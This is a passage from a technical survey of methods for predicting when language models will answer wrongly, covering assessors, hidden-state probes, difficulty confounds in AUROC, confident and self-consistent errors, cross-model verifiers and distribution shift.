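Models may have a clearer advantage when explaining their own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped other models predict its behaviour. Explanations from different models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. But predicting what a model will do is different from predicting whether its answer is true, which also depends on facts outside the model.

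### Predicting success from past results

Some outside predictors, often called assessors, learn from a model's past results to predict whether it will succeed on a new question. To make a prediction, they need only the question, not the model's hidden states or its answer.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built assessors for 15 language models using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A language model rated each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. A nineteenth number described how hard the answer was to guess. Each assessor was a random forest trained to predict its target model's success from these 19 numbers.

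The baselines were a Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the questions and a random forest that used averaged word vectors. The table gives average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate target models.

| Test questions | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

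Assessors trained on the demand ratings matched the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks and did better on new ones. Once the ratings existed, training an assessor took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor. On new benchmarks, the assessors' AUROC was 0.826 for GPT-4o but only 0.710 for the reasoning model o1.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of a probe tested on a single dataset, because an assessor can do well across 63 tasks by separating easy tasks from hard ones. Microsoft's article about the method, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. But the corresponding numbers in the 2025 paper are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, which fall to 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones.

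A language model can also estimate another system's accuracy on a benchmark before seeing any of that system's results on it. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a system's name, a few public facts about it and some sample questions. On seven benchmarks, the estimates explained 50% to 89% of the differences in accuracy between systems. In two larger sets of tests, they were about as accurate as estimates based on four to eight graded answers from the system itself.

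Much of this seems to come from background knowledge about known systems. On eight benchmarks released after its training cutoff, Opus 5.5 ordered pairs of systems correctly only 2 percentage points more often than simply ordering them by release date would, a difference that could be due to chance.

Opus 5.5 was much worse at predicting which questions were hard than at predicting how systems would differ. On four of five large benchmarks, its estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, but its difficulty ratings explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. Such estimates can therefore help people choose a system, but they are much less useful for deciding which of its answers to trust.

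## How early in an answer can failure be predicted?

A failure predictor can run before the model writes anything, partway through the answer, or at the end. An early warning saves more computation, because the system can switch to another model before generating a long answer. But an early predictor has less information, since the hidden states at the end of a question can't reflect a mistake the model makes 3,000 tokens later.

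### Before the first token

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a probe trained on trivia questions predicts success on other kinds of question. They recorded the hidden state h at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and averaged the hidden states separately for questions it got right and wrong. With μ for the midpoint between the two averages, a new question's score is

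w = average for right − average for wrong

score = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

The method estimates only the two averages, so it needs little data. A probe fitted on about 160 questions was usable, and one fitted on 2,560 worked as well as one fitted on 48,540.

They tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The two baselines were the model's stated confidence and a classifier trained on OpenAI's text embeddings of the questions. They trained both the probe and the classifier only on TriviaQA. The table shows AUROC averaged over the six models.

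| Test questions | Probe | Question embeddings | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The embeddings did slightly better on new trivia questions but transferred much worse. A second language model of similar size would have been a harder baseline, since such models did nearly as well as a model's own hidden states in experiments by Ashuach and colleagues.

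No method predicted success on GSM8K much better than chance. Arithmetic can't be the obstacle, because the probe worked on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?". But probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well on new GSM8K problems, so the hidden states contain some relevant information, in a different direction from the one that works for trivia.

On factual questions, the score seems to measure how familiar the subject is. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" scored lowest. For Mistral 7B, questions about the birth years of Darwin, Einstein and A. A. Milne all scored near the top, although the model got Milne's wrong by ten years.

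Lugoloobi and colleagues had more success on maths by training on maths. Their linear probe predicted Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's failures with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the words in the problem and 0.61 for the problem's length. On competition problems that thousands of school students had attempted, linear probes predicted the students' difficulty ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation), but the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. The success-rate probe still identified the problems that GPT-OSS-20B would fail better than the students' ratings did.

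Prediction got harder when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. Between its low and high effort settings, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. That AUROC is an average over three test sets, one of which has only 30 problems, and the model got 28 of those right at high effort. The evidence is stronger on 2,975 competition problems, where the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Prediction probably got harder because, with more reasoning, the result depends more on what happens after the model reads the question. The correlation may also have fallen because five attempts per problem are too few to distinguish success rates well when most are near 100%.

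Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to choose between models. For each question, their router picks the model i with the highest value of

p_i − λ × c_i

where p_i is the probe's estimate of success, c_i is the model's usual cost and λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, the router matched the best model's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. On GSM8K, it mostly saved money by choosing a small maths model that was already as accurate as the expensive one, so always using the small model would have worked as well.

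Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, ran a similar test on code. Qwen3-4B attempted 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and passed the tests on 40% of them at the first attempt. A linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, so Di Cicco removed its effect from the hidden states. For each of their 2,560 numbers, a regression on the training tasks finds the straight line that best predicts the number from the prompt's length. The probe then gets only the remainder:

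h′_j = h_j − (a_j + b_j × length)

AUROC fell only to 0.842, so the probe was not just measuring length. But length is a weak measure of difficulty, and Di Cicco did not control for the benchmark's own easy, medium and hard labels. On the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that predicting from only the words in the task gave an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compared with 0.91 for their probe.

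### The first 48 tokens

Once the model starts writing an answer, its hidden states can reflect the attempt as well as the question. Yuan and colleagues' probe was applied after one reasoning step, and Gnosis was applied to unfinished solutions. Both predicted failure better than chance, but such early predictions can reflect the difficulty of the question rather than anything in the attempt.

Kirin examined this possibility with Ouro-RLTT, a "looped" model of 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model answered logic questions, in which it had to work out from a short list of facts and rules whether a given statement was true or false, or whether the list left the matter open. The probe used hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and was tested only on answers that had not yet stated a conclusion.

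On 412 test answers, 45 of them wrong, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence, measured by the average and lowest log-probability of the same 48 tokens, had an AUROC of 0.515. Kirin's further tests show three ways such a result can mislead, even though the difference looks like a sign of failure in the reasoning itself.

### Question difficulty

Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard one ten times each, and gets nine right on the easy problem and one right on the hard one. A score that is high for every attempt at the easy problem and low for every attempt at the hard one can't distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem. Yet of the 100 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt, it ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of 0.90.

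Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits AUROC into two parts to show what is going on:

AUROC = s × AUROC within problems + (1 − s) × AUROC between problems

Here s is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example, s is 0.18 and the AUROC within problems is 0.5. Many studies sample only one answer per problem, which makes s zero, so even a high AUROC can't show whether their probes detect anything about the attempt.

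Differences in problem difficulty can greatly inflate a predictor's measured accuracy. On 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut found that a measure of problem difficulty, with no access to the solution being scored, had an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, among solutions to the same problem.

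Kirin tested for difficulty on 1,164 new logic questions by adding six facts about each question to the token-confidence baseline. These included the prompt's length and the number of rules and proof steps. The table shows AUROC across all questions, and then on 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question. DeBERTa is a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to predict success from the prompt and the same 48 tokens.

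| Predictor | Across questions | Same question |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence and question facts | 0.681 | 0.52 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.734 | 0.69 |
| DeBERTa, text only | 0.701 | 0.72 |

Across questions, a baseline using six simple facts predicted failure as well as the hidden states did, and the gain from combining the two could be due to chance. The baseline had an advantage because one of the six facts was which option is correct, which isn't known for a new question.

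Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. Difficulty is equal for both answers, so the probe must detect something about the attempt. But DeBERTa did about as well, so the visible text seems to contain much of the same information.

The probe may mainly detect attempts that are rushing to a conclusion. In 78% of the 237 right–wrong pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others.

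The result has not carried over to other settings. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs correctly on another version of the model. Both results are consistent with guessing.

An early probe is also useful only before there are finished answers to compare. Once Kirin had four finished answers to each question, adding the probe's score to a baseline that included how much those answers agreed brought no measurable improvement.

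### Answers already in the text

In earlier versions of the study, Kirin's probe covered all the text before the line marked "FINAL ANSWER". But models often reach their conclusion in the reasoning and then repeat it on that line. Of 1,557 readable answers to logic questions, 56% had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so a probe applied there is partly checking a stated answer rather than predicting whether the model will get it right.

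Cutting the text earlier can introduce a different leak. On GSM8K, Kirin had cut each solution just before the correct number first appeared. A wrong solution may never contain that number, in which case its text continued to the final line. Text length therefore depended on whether the solution was right, and a probe could learn to predict correctness from length alone.

Using the same number of tokens from every answer solves the second problem. To address the first, Kirin wrote rules to exclude answers that had already stated a conclusion, with phrases such as "the answer is C". The rules missed one format, a bold "Final Answer" heading, in 15 answers from the first set. Removing those answers hardly changed the result.

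In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that for finished answers too, ten simple features of the text matched or beat hidden-state probes at predicting failure on new data.

### Labels that reflect the token limit

A short token limit can cause unfinished solutions to be labeled as errors, as happened with Kirin's GSM8K labels, and a probe can then score well by predicting length. On the logic questions, about a quarter of the answers never reached a readable conclusion, and the hidden states predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.713. Kirin excluded these answers from the logic results, so those results don't cover answers that don't finish.

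The token limit affects some models much more than others. Bulut tested two small reasoning models on a set of MATH problems, excluding those they solved almost immediately. Ministral-3 3B solved none of the remaining problems within 1,024 tokens but 79% within 8,192, while Gemma-4 E4B stayed at 10% to 12%. With a short limit, most of the Ministral answers counted as errors would have been unfinished.

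Di Cicco's code study may have the same problem, because it capped each program at 1,024 tokens. Some of the 266 failures could be programs that were cut off, and removing the effect of prompt length doesn't remove the effect of program length.

### Three kinds of failure in long reasoning

A model can reason for 16,000 tokens before giving a wrong answer. Fixing the answer requires knowing whether the problem was too hard, one step ruined the solution, or the model failed by chance. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues distinguish these cases by restarting the model from different points in a failed solution.

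They had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each write 144,000 solutions to hard maths problems, and divided every solution into steps of at least 400 tokens. For wrong solutions, they kept the text up to a given step and let the model continue from there, usually eight times. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer estimates V_t, the chance of success after step t. They then take the best chance at that step or any later one:

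V*_t = the largest V_u for any step u from t onwards

A solution counts as recoverable at step t if V*_t is above 0.1. This gives three types of failure:

- A capability gap is not recoverable even at step 0, before any reasoning.
- A near miss is still recoverable at the last step.
- In the remaining cases, which the paper calls PITs, the solution starts out recoverable and stops being so at one particular step.

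Here is an invented example of each, with the success rates of eight continuations from five points:

| Continued after step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruined by one step | .50 | 0 | .38 | 0 | 0 |
| Near miss | .50 | .63 | .25 | .38 | .25 |

In the second row, step 6 is the failing step. The zero after step 2 doesn't count, because three continuations from step 4 still succeeded.

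For the 8-billion-parameter model, 53% of wrong solutions were capability gaps, 38% were ruined by one step and 9% were near misses. The true share of capability gaps may be lower, because each continuation could use only 4,096 tokens, about a quarter of what the original solutions were allowed, and some of these problems may need a longer attempt.

### Errors that the probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues trained a correctness probe, a small transformer that processes the hidden states of all the steps in a solution. By the end of a solution, it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's advantage is too large to be chance, but smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the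 required margin.

An error counted as missed if the probe gave the solution at least a 50% chance of being right. For the 8B model, the probe missed 80% of capability gaps, 81% of solutions ruined by one step and 47% of near misses.

These rates look worse than the AUROC does because only 17% of the solutions were wrong. A constant score of 0.83 would be well calibrated but would miss every error at this threshold.

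The type of error affects what to do with a flagged answer. By these figures, near misses make up about a fifth of the errors the probe catches, compared with 9% of all errors. But nearly half of the caught errors are capability gaps, where another attempt by the same model is unlikely to help.

A lower score doesn't reliably indicate one type of failure either. The correctness probe gave a solution ruined by one step a higher score than a near miss 76% of the time. A second probe, which used the same hidden states but was trained with the continuations' success rates as targets for wrong solutions, did so only 40% of the time. The probes' training also differed in other ways, so the targets may not explain the whole reversal.

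A classifier trained to separate capability gaps from solutions ruined by one step did only moderately well. Its AUROC for the 8B model was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best baseline without internal information. The classifier works only on solutions already known to be wrong.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Subhnil and colleagues found that the correctness score hardly drops at the step where the reasoning fails, so it would be hard to catch failures by watching for a sudden drop. For the 8B model, the predicted chance of success was only 0.005 lower at the failing step than at other steps at a similar point in the same solution. For the 4B model, they found no difference.

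They then trained a probe to pick out the failing step in a finished solution. Its rival was a rule that uses only the number of steps, L:

predicted step = f × (L − 1), rounded

The rule works fairly well because the failing step typically comes about three quarters of the way through a solution. With f = 0.75, the rule would give step 15 of a 21-step solution.

On 2,289 solutions by the 4B model, the probe came within two steps of the failing step 46.3% of the time, and the rule 46.9%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes gained 2.6 points with one version of the training loss and showed no clear gain with the other. For the 8B model, the only probe tested was trained on the success rates, and it did worse than the rule (42.9% against 50.3%).

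Even a hit leaves a lot to search, since two steps either side of the prediction can cover 2,000 tokens or more.

The hidden states may still contain the information. The labels come from a few continuations at every second step, so many of the "failing steps" may be slightly wrong. Because of an alignment error, the hidden state recorded for the final step also came from an earlier step in about half of the solutions.

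Continuing the solution from different points is a better way to find the failing step. A search that tested 6.6 points per solution came within two steps of it 80% of the time, although it used the same continuations that had defined the failing step. The search would need at least 26 continuations per solution and a way to tell which are correct, such as a known answer or a set of tests. An operator who has that can check the original answer directly.

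In live use, a low score gives an operator a reason to withhold or check the whole answer. It doesn't identify a step to return to, and it doesn't show whether to retry or use a stronger model. Rules for stopping early have the same limitation, since a score that falls during the reasoning may only mean that the problem is hard.

Large models also struggle to locate failures when asked directly. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) gave models records of failed tasks in which several AI agents had worked together. Two versions of GPT-5.6 correctly identified the failing step in 51% and 52% of cases from automatically generated systems, and in 25% and 36% of cases from hand-built ones. They identified the responsible agent more often, in 57% to 68% of cases.

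## Can failure predictors catch confident errors?

When a model is unsure, a threshold on softmax confidence can hold its answer back, and a hedged tone may prompt the reader to check it. Neither safeguard catches confident errors, and a threshold high enough to stop them would also stop most of the right answers. Most of a model's errors can be confident ones, as they were when GPT-6 Sol judged other texts. A failure predictor that catches only errors the model was unsure about adds little to the scores the model already provides, and a good AUROC over all errors doesn't show that it also catches confident ones.

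### Three meanings of "confident"

A model can give its answer a high token probability, state high confidence in it, or repeat it in every sample. These signs of confidence often occur together, but not always.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, collected wrong answers whose per-token probability averaged at least .95, from instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answering PopQA and TriviaQA questions. When they sampled ten more answers to each question, the models kept returning the same false answer for 68% of these errors. Answers varied for the other third, so resampling could have exposed those errors. One likely reason they varied despite the high average is that a per-token average can hide a single low-probability word. Stated confidence can diverge from token probability even more. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found little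 or no correlation between the two for two models translating text.

Instruction tuning makes errors with a high token probability much more common. Answers above the .95 threshold were wrong 3% of the time for the base version of Qwen3-8B and 26% for the tuned version, although the tuned version also had more than three times as many answers above the threshold. Across five pairs of models, tuning multiplied the number of these errors by 10 to 35. The chat format accounts for part of the increase, but in a separate comparison of three models, the tuned versions still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors as the base versions when given plain prompts like the base versions'.

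### Errors that repeat in every sample

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same in all 15 further samples from the model. The model generates the first answer by always picking the most likely token, and the other 15 are sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Two answers count as having the same meaning if a natural language inference model finds that each implies the other.

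The low temperature makes repeated answers more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, sampling squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. If a one-token answer has a probability of .80 and there is only one alternative, the answer then comes up 94% of the time, and all 15 samples agree on it 40% of the time. Some self-consistent errors may therefore have a softmax confidence well below .95.

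Tan and colleagues counted errors by nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model may correct some of a smaller model's self-consistent errors, but give the same wrong answer every time to questions where the smaller model's answers varied. Resampling can therefore expose a smaller share of larger models' errors.

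To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built one test set whose errors were all self-consistent and another whose errors all varied. Both sets had the same number of errors and an equal number of right answers. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

| Predictor | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
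| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe combined with a second model's probe | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy misses these errors almost by definition, since they can at best tie with the right answers that the model also repeats.

The probe's drop is more informative because self-consistent errors aren't defined by hidden states. Across four models and both datasets, the probe's AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, 0.06 to 0.14 lower than on errors that varied. It still beat all three output-side scores in every case. Hidden states therefore contain some information about self-consistent errors, but less than about others.

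### Adding a second model

The last row of the table shows Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe. It passes the question and answer through a second model, the verifier, and trains another probe on the verifier's hidden states. If s_M is the error score from the answering model's probe and s_V is the score from the verifier's, then

score = (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V

where validation data determine the weight λ. With Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier for Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

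The method relies on different models making different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But this is only one pair of models, and the Llama model probably answered many of those questions correctly because it is five times as large.

A large verifier can make the answering model's own hidden states almost redundant. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors from SciQ, a probe on the model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B reached 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with Qwen2.5-7B's probe. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, which uses only the verifier. Combining helped more with the small Llama-3.2-3B, whose probe scored 0.813 alone and 0.845 in combination. Small verifiers seem to fail on partly different questions from the answering model, while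 a large verifier may help mainly because it can answer more questions correctly.

A second model can also help without any training. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) flags an answer when a second model gives the answer's tokens a low probability. On MMLU, this averaged an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy. But when Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that both models share. Their figures cover all errors, not just confident ones.

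Choosing a verifier from another model family may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models accept the same false claim, using 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate at which both accept the same one is

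p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The average correlation was .36 for pairs from the same family and .26 for pairs from different families when linear probes were the judges. If both error rates are 10%, the lower correlation would reduce shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving both error rates instead would reduce them to 2.0%. In the experiments, pairing across families lowered shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

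These results look worse than Tan and colleagues' 9.6% partly because of the task. If two models both misjudge a true-or-false claim, they must give the same answer, but on an open question they can be wrong in different ways.

### Falsehoods that the model retrieves like facts

A model may retrieve facts and learned falsehoods by the same process. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model that relies on this association may name Chicago as Obama's birthplace instead of Honolulu.

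Researchers had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences, then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classed an error as "associated" with the subject if the change was larger than the average change for right answers. About 16% of errors met this condition. These errors made up 14% of all answers about the most popular group of subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

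A probe on the last token separated associated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.93 for other errors. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.86 for other errors but 0.49 for associated errors, so the model was typically as confident in an associated error as in a right answer.

Some of this difficulty arises because Cheang and colleagues selected errors that depend on the subject's name as strongly as correct answers do, so the similarity in hidden states is partly a result of the selection. The probe also used the last layer, where probes often do worse than in middle layers. Even so, the gap between 0.69 and 0.93 is large. Retrieval would also explain why a model repeats the same falsehood in every sample.

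### Truth or the model's own judgement

A probe trained on correctness labels can also fail on confident errors if it has learned to detect whether the model would judge an answer right, rather than whether the answer is right. The two usually agree, so such a probe could still score well on most answers.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examined cases where the two conflict. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered maths problems and questions about film actors, then said whether each answer was correct. Lu kept only clear judgements, where the probability of "yes" was at least .7 or at most .3, and took the hidden states from the answer, before the model saw the request for a judgement.

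Lu built simple probes by subtracting the average hidden state of wrong answers from that of right ones. Each probe came from one subject and scored answers in the other. In all eight tests, wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to score higher than right answers that it rejected, with probabilities between .57 and .87. Lu then tried to isolate a direction for correctness by comparing right and wrong answers that the model had judged the same way. Even on new questions from the same subject, this direction ranked the rejected right answers above the endorsed wrong ones in only one of eight cases, Llama-3.1-8B on maths.

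A probe that follows the model's judgement will miss wrong answers that the model judges correct. But the conflicting answers are a selected group, and Lu did not test probes fitted to separate right from wrong answers as well as possible. Fitted probes seem to detect information beyond the model's judgement, at least on familiar tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.63 for P(True), which measures that judgement directly.

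### Errors on questions the model can answer

Some confident errors occur even when a model has the knowledge to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then changed the text before the question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and 10% to 40% of these errors had certainty above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones.

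These errors recur across introductions more often than chance would predict. When Simhi and colleagues compared two such introductions for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the sets of high-probability errors overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, divide errors into two types by varying the prompt and sampling settings. If any paraphrase, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. If every variant fails and the model never expresses uncertainty, the error is a confabulation.

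Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, with ten paraphrases per question. Of the errors, 62% were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When they added an instruction that allowed the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4%, and 32% of errors became expressions of uncertainty. Most of the apparent confabulations were therefore guesses that the models made when they weren't given the option to express uncertainty.

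Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of the remaining confabulations, compared with 36% of semantic illusions, though results varied widely between detectors. Detectors that used internal states caught confabulations more often than semantic illusions. This fits Cheang and colleagues' result if confabulations mostly occur when the model has nothing to retrieve, while semantic illusions come from a misleading association.

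The labels only roughly indicate what a model knows. For a typical semantic illusion, the model answered only 13% to 17% of paraphrases correctly, so some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses. In a confabulation, the model can also give a different wrong answer each time.

### A test on financial questions

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) studies confident errors separately from other errors. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answered FinQA questions, which require calculating a figure, such as a percentage change, from a company's financial filing. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called an answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

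The output-side baselines were P(True), three scores based on token log-probabilities, and a classifier trained on those four scores. Both linear probes used hidden states from a layer two thirds of the way through the network. One used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and the other used the average over the whole answer. The table gives AUROC among confident answers only.

| Model | Best single output score | Output scores combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
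|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe on the answer beat the best output score by 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC. But the probe before the answer did nearly as well, so much of the signal must come from the question and the filing rather than the particular mistake. In a pilot that included all answers, a probe on a randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-8B reached 0.625 using only surface features of the text, so an AUROC of 0.70 is less impressive than it looks when compared with chance (0.5).

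The probe had one of its largest advantages over the combined output scores on answers where the model used the right numbers but calculated wrongly. Its AUROC on these answers was 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for the combined scores. This fits the results of the addition experiments.

Reviewing the 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers that the probe rated most suspicious would catch 40% of the model's confident errors, compared with 23% using P(True). Reviewers would check the same number of answers either way, so this is better evidence of a gain than Carmichael's one-in-eight figure. The other 60% of confident errors would still get through. A separate verifier that analyses the written reasoning might catch some of the faulty calculations, but Wang did not test one.

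The evidence from TAT-QA, a second financial dataset, is weaker. Each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors there, and the probe's advantage could be due to chance for two of the three models. Training on one dataset and testing on the other lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16.

### What one model's hidden states can reveal

A predictor that uses only one model's internals should catch some fluent guesses and some miscalculations, because the model computes them differently from right answers. It can also learn which kinds of question the model often gets wrong, which may explain part of the probes' success on repeated errors.

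Isolated false beliefs are much harder to catch. Suppose a model has learned a thousand birth dates from equally common and consistent sources, and one of the dates is wrong. The model may process the wrong date in the same way as the correct ones, so neither a larger probe nor labels for other people's dates would help. Catching the error requires outside information, such as a reliable document or a second model that learned the correct date.

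## Do failure predictors still work on new tasks and manipulated inputs?

Developers usually train a failure predictor on a few benchmarks and then apply it to whatever people ask. This difference between training data and real use, called distribution shift, can make a good predictor useless. For example, Orgad and colleagues' probes rarely beat a simple score that requires no training when tested on new tasks.

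### How a shortcut reverses

A predictor can learn any pattern that correlates with errors in its training data, even one unrelated to why the answers are wrong. Suppose the training set consists of trivia questions. The model answers in a few words when it has learned the fact and at length when it hasn't, so wrong answers tend to be long. The new task is to write explanations, where short answers tend to be wrong because they leave something out. The table gives four right and four wrong answers from each set, and the AUROC of a predictor that rates shorter answers as more likely to be right.

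| Dataset | Tokens in right answers | Tokens in wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 2, 3, 4, 9 | 6, 10, 12, 15 | 0.94 |
| Explanations | 8, 11, 14, 20 | 3, 5, 9, 12 | 0.19 |

Testing on new trivia questions wouldn't expose the problem, because the shortcut works there too. A probe that also detects a genuine sign of error can still do worse on a new task. If both patterns reduce the training loss, the probe learns to use both, and on the new task they push its score in opposite directions.

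### The first tests on question answering

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied this problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, before today's chat models existed. They trained BERT to find answers in Wikipedia passages from SQuAD. Half of their test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, which took their passages from sources such as news stories and web snippets.

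Answers with a softmax confidence of .6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD, the familiar dataset, but only 45% of the time on the unfamiliar ones. No single threshold suits both, because one strict enough for the unfamiliar datasets rejects many correct answers on SQuAD.

Kamath and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether an answer was right from the passage length, the answer length and the five largest softmax probabilities. They trained it on a combination of SQuAD and a second dataset, then tested it on a combination of SQuAD and a third. The table shows how many questions each method could answer at a given accuracy, averaged over 20 choices of the second and third datasets.

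| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Softmax confidence, with BERT also trained on the second dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Predictor trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Predictor trained on SQuAD and the second dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Training the predictor on a second dataset helped it on a third, but most of the possible improvement was not achieved. The gain was larger when the second and third datasets were similar. Training on either TriviaQA or SearchQA, which both use web snippets, helped with the other, while no dataset helped much with HotpotQA's multi-step questions.

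Without passage length as an input, the predictor's coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Longer passages contain more possible answers, but passage length also indicates which dataset a question comes from. The predictor's lead over softmax confidence nearly vanished when all the test questions came from one source, so much of its success probably came from distinguishing familiar sources from unfamiliar ones.

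### Balancing out the answer's length and style

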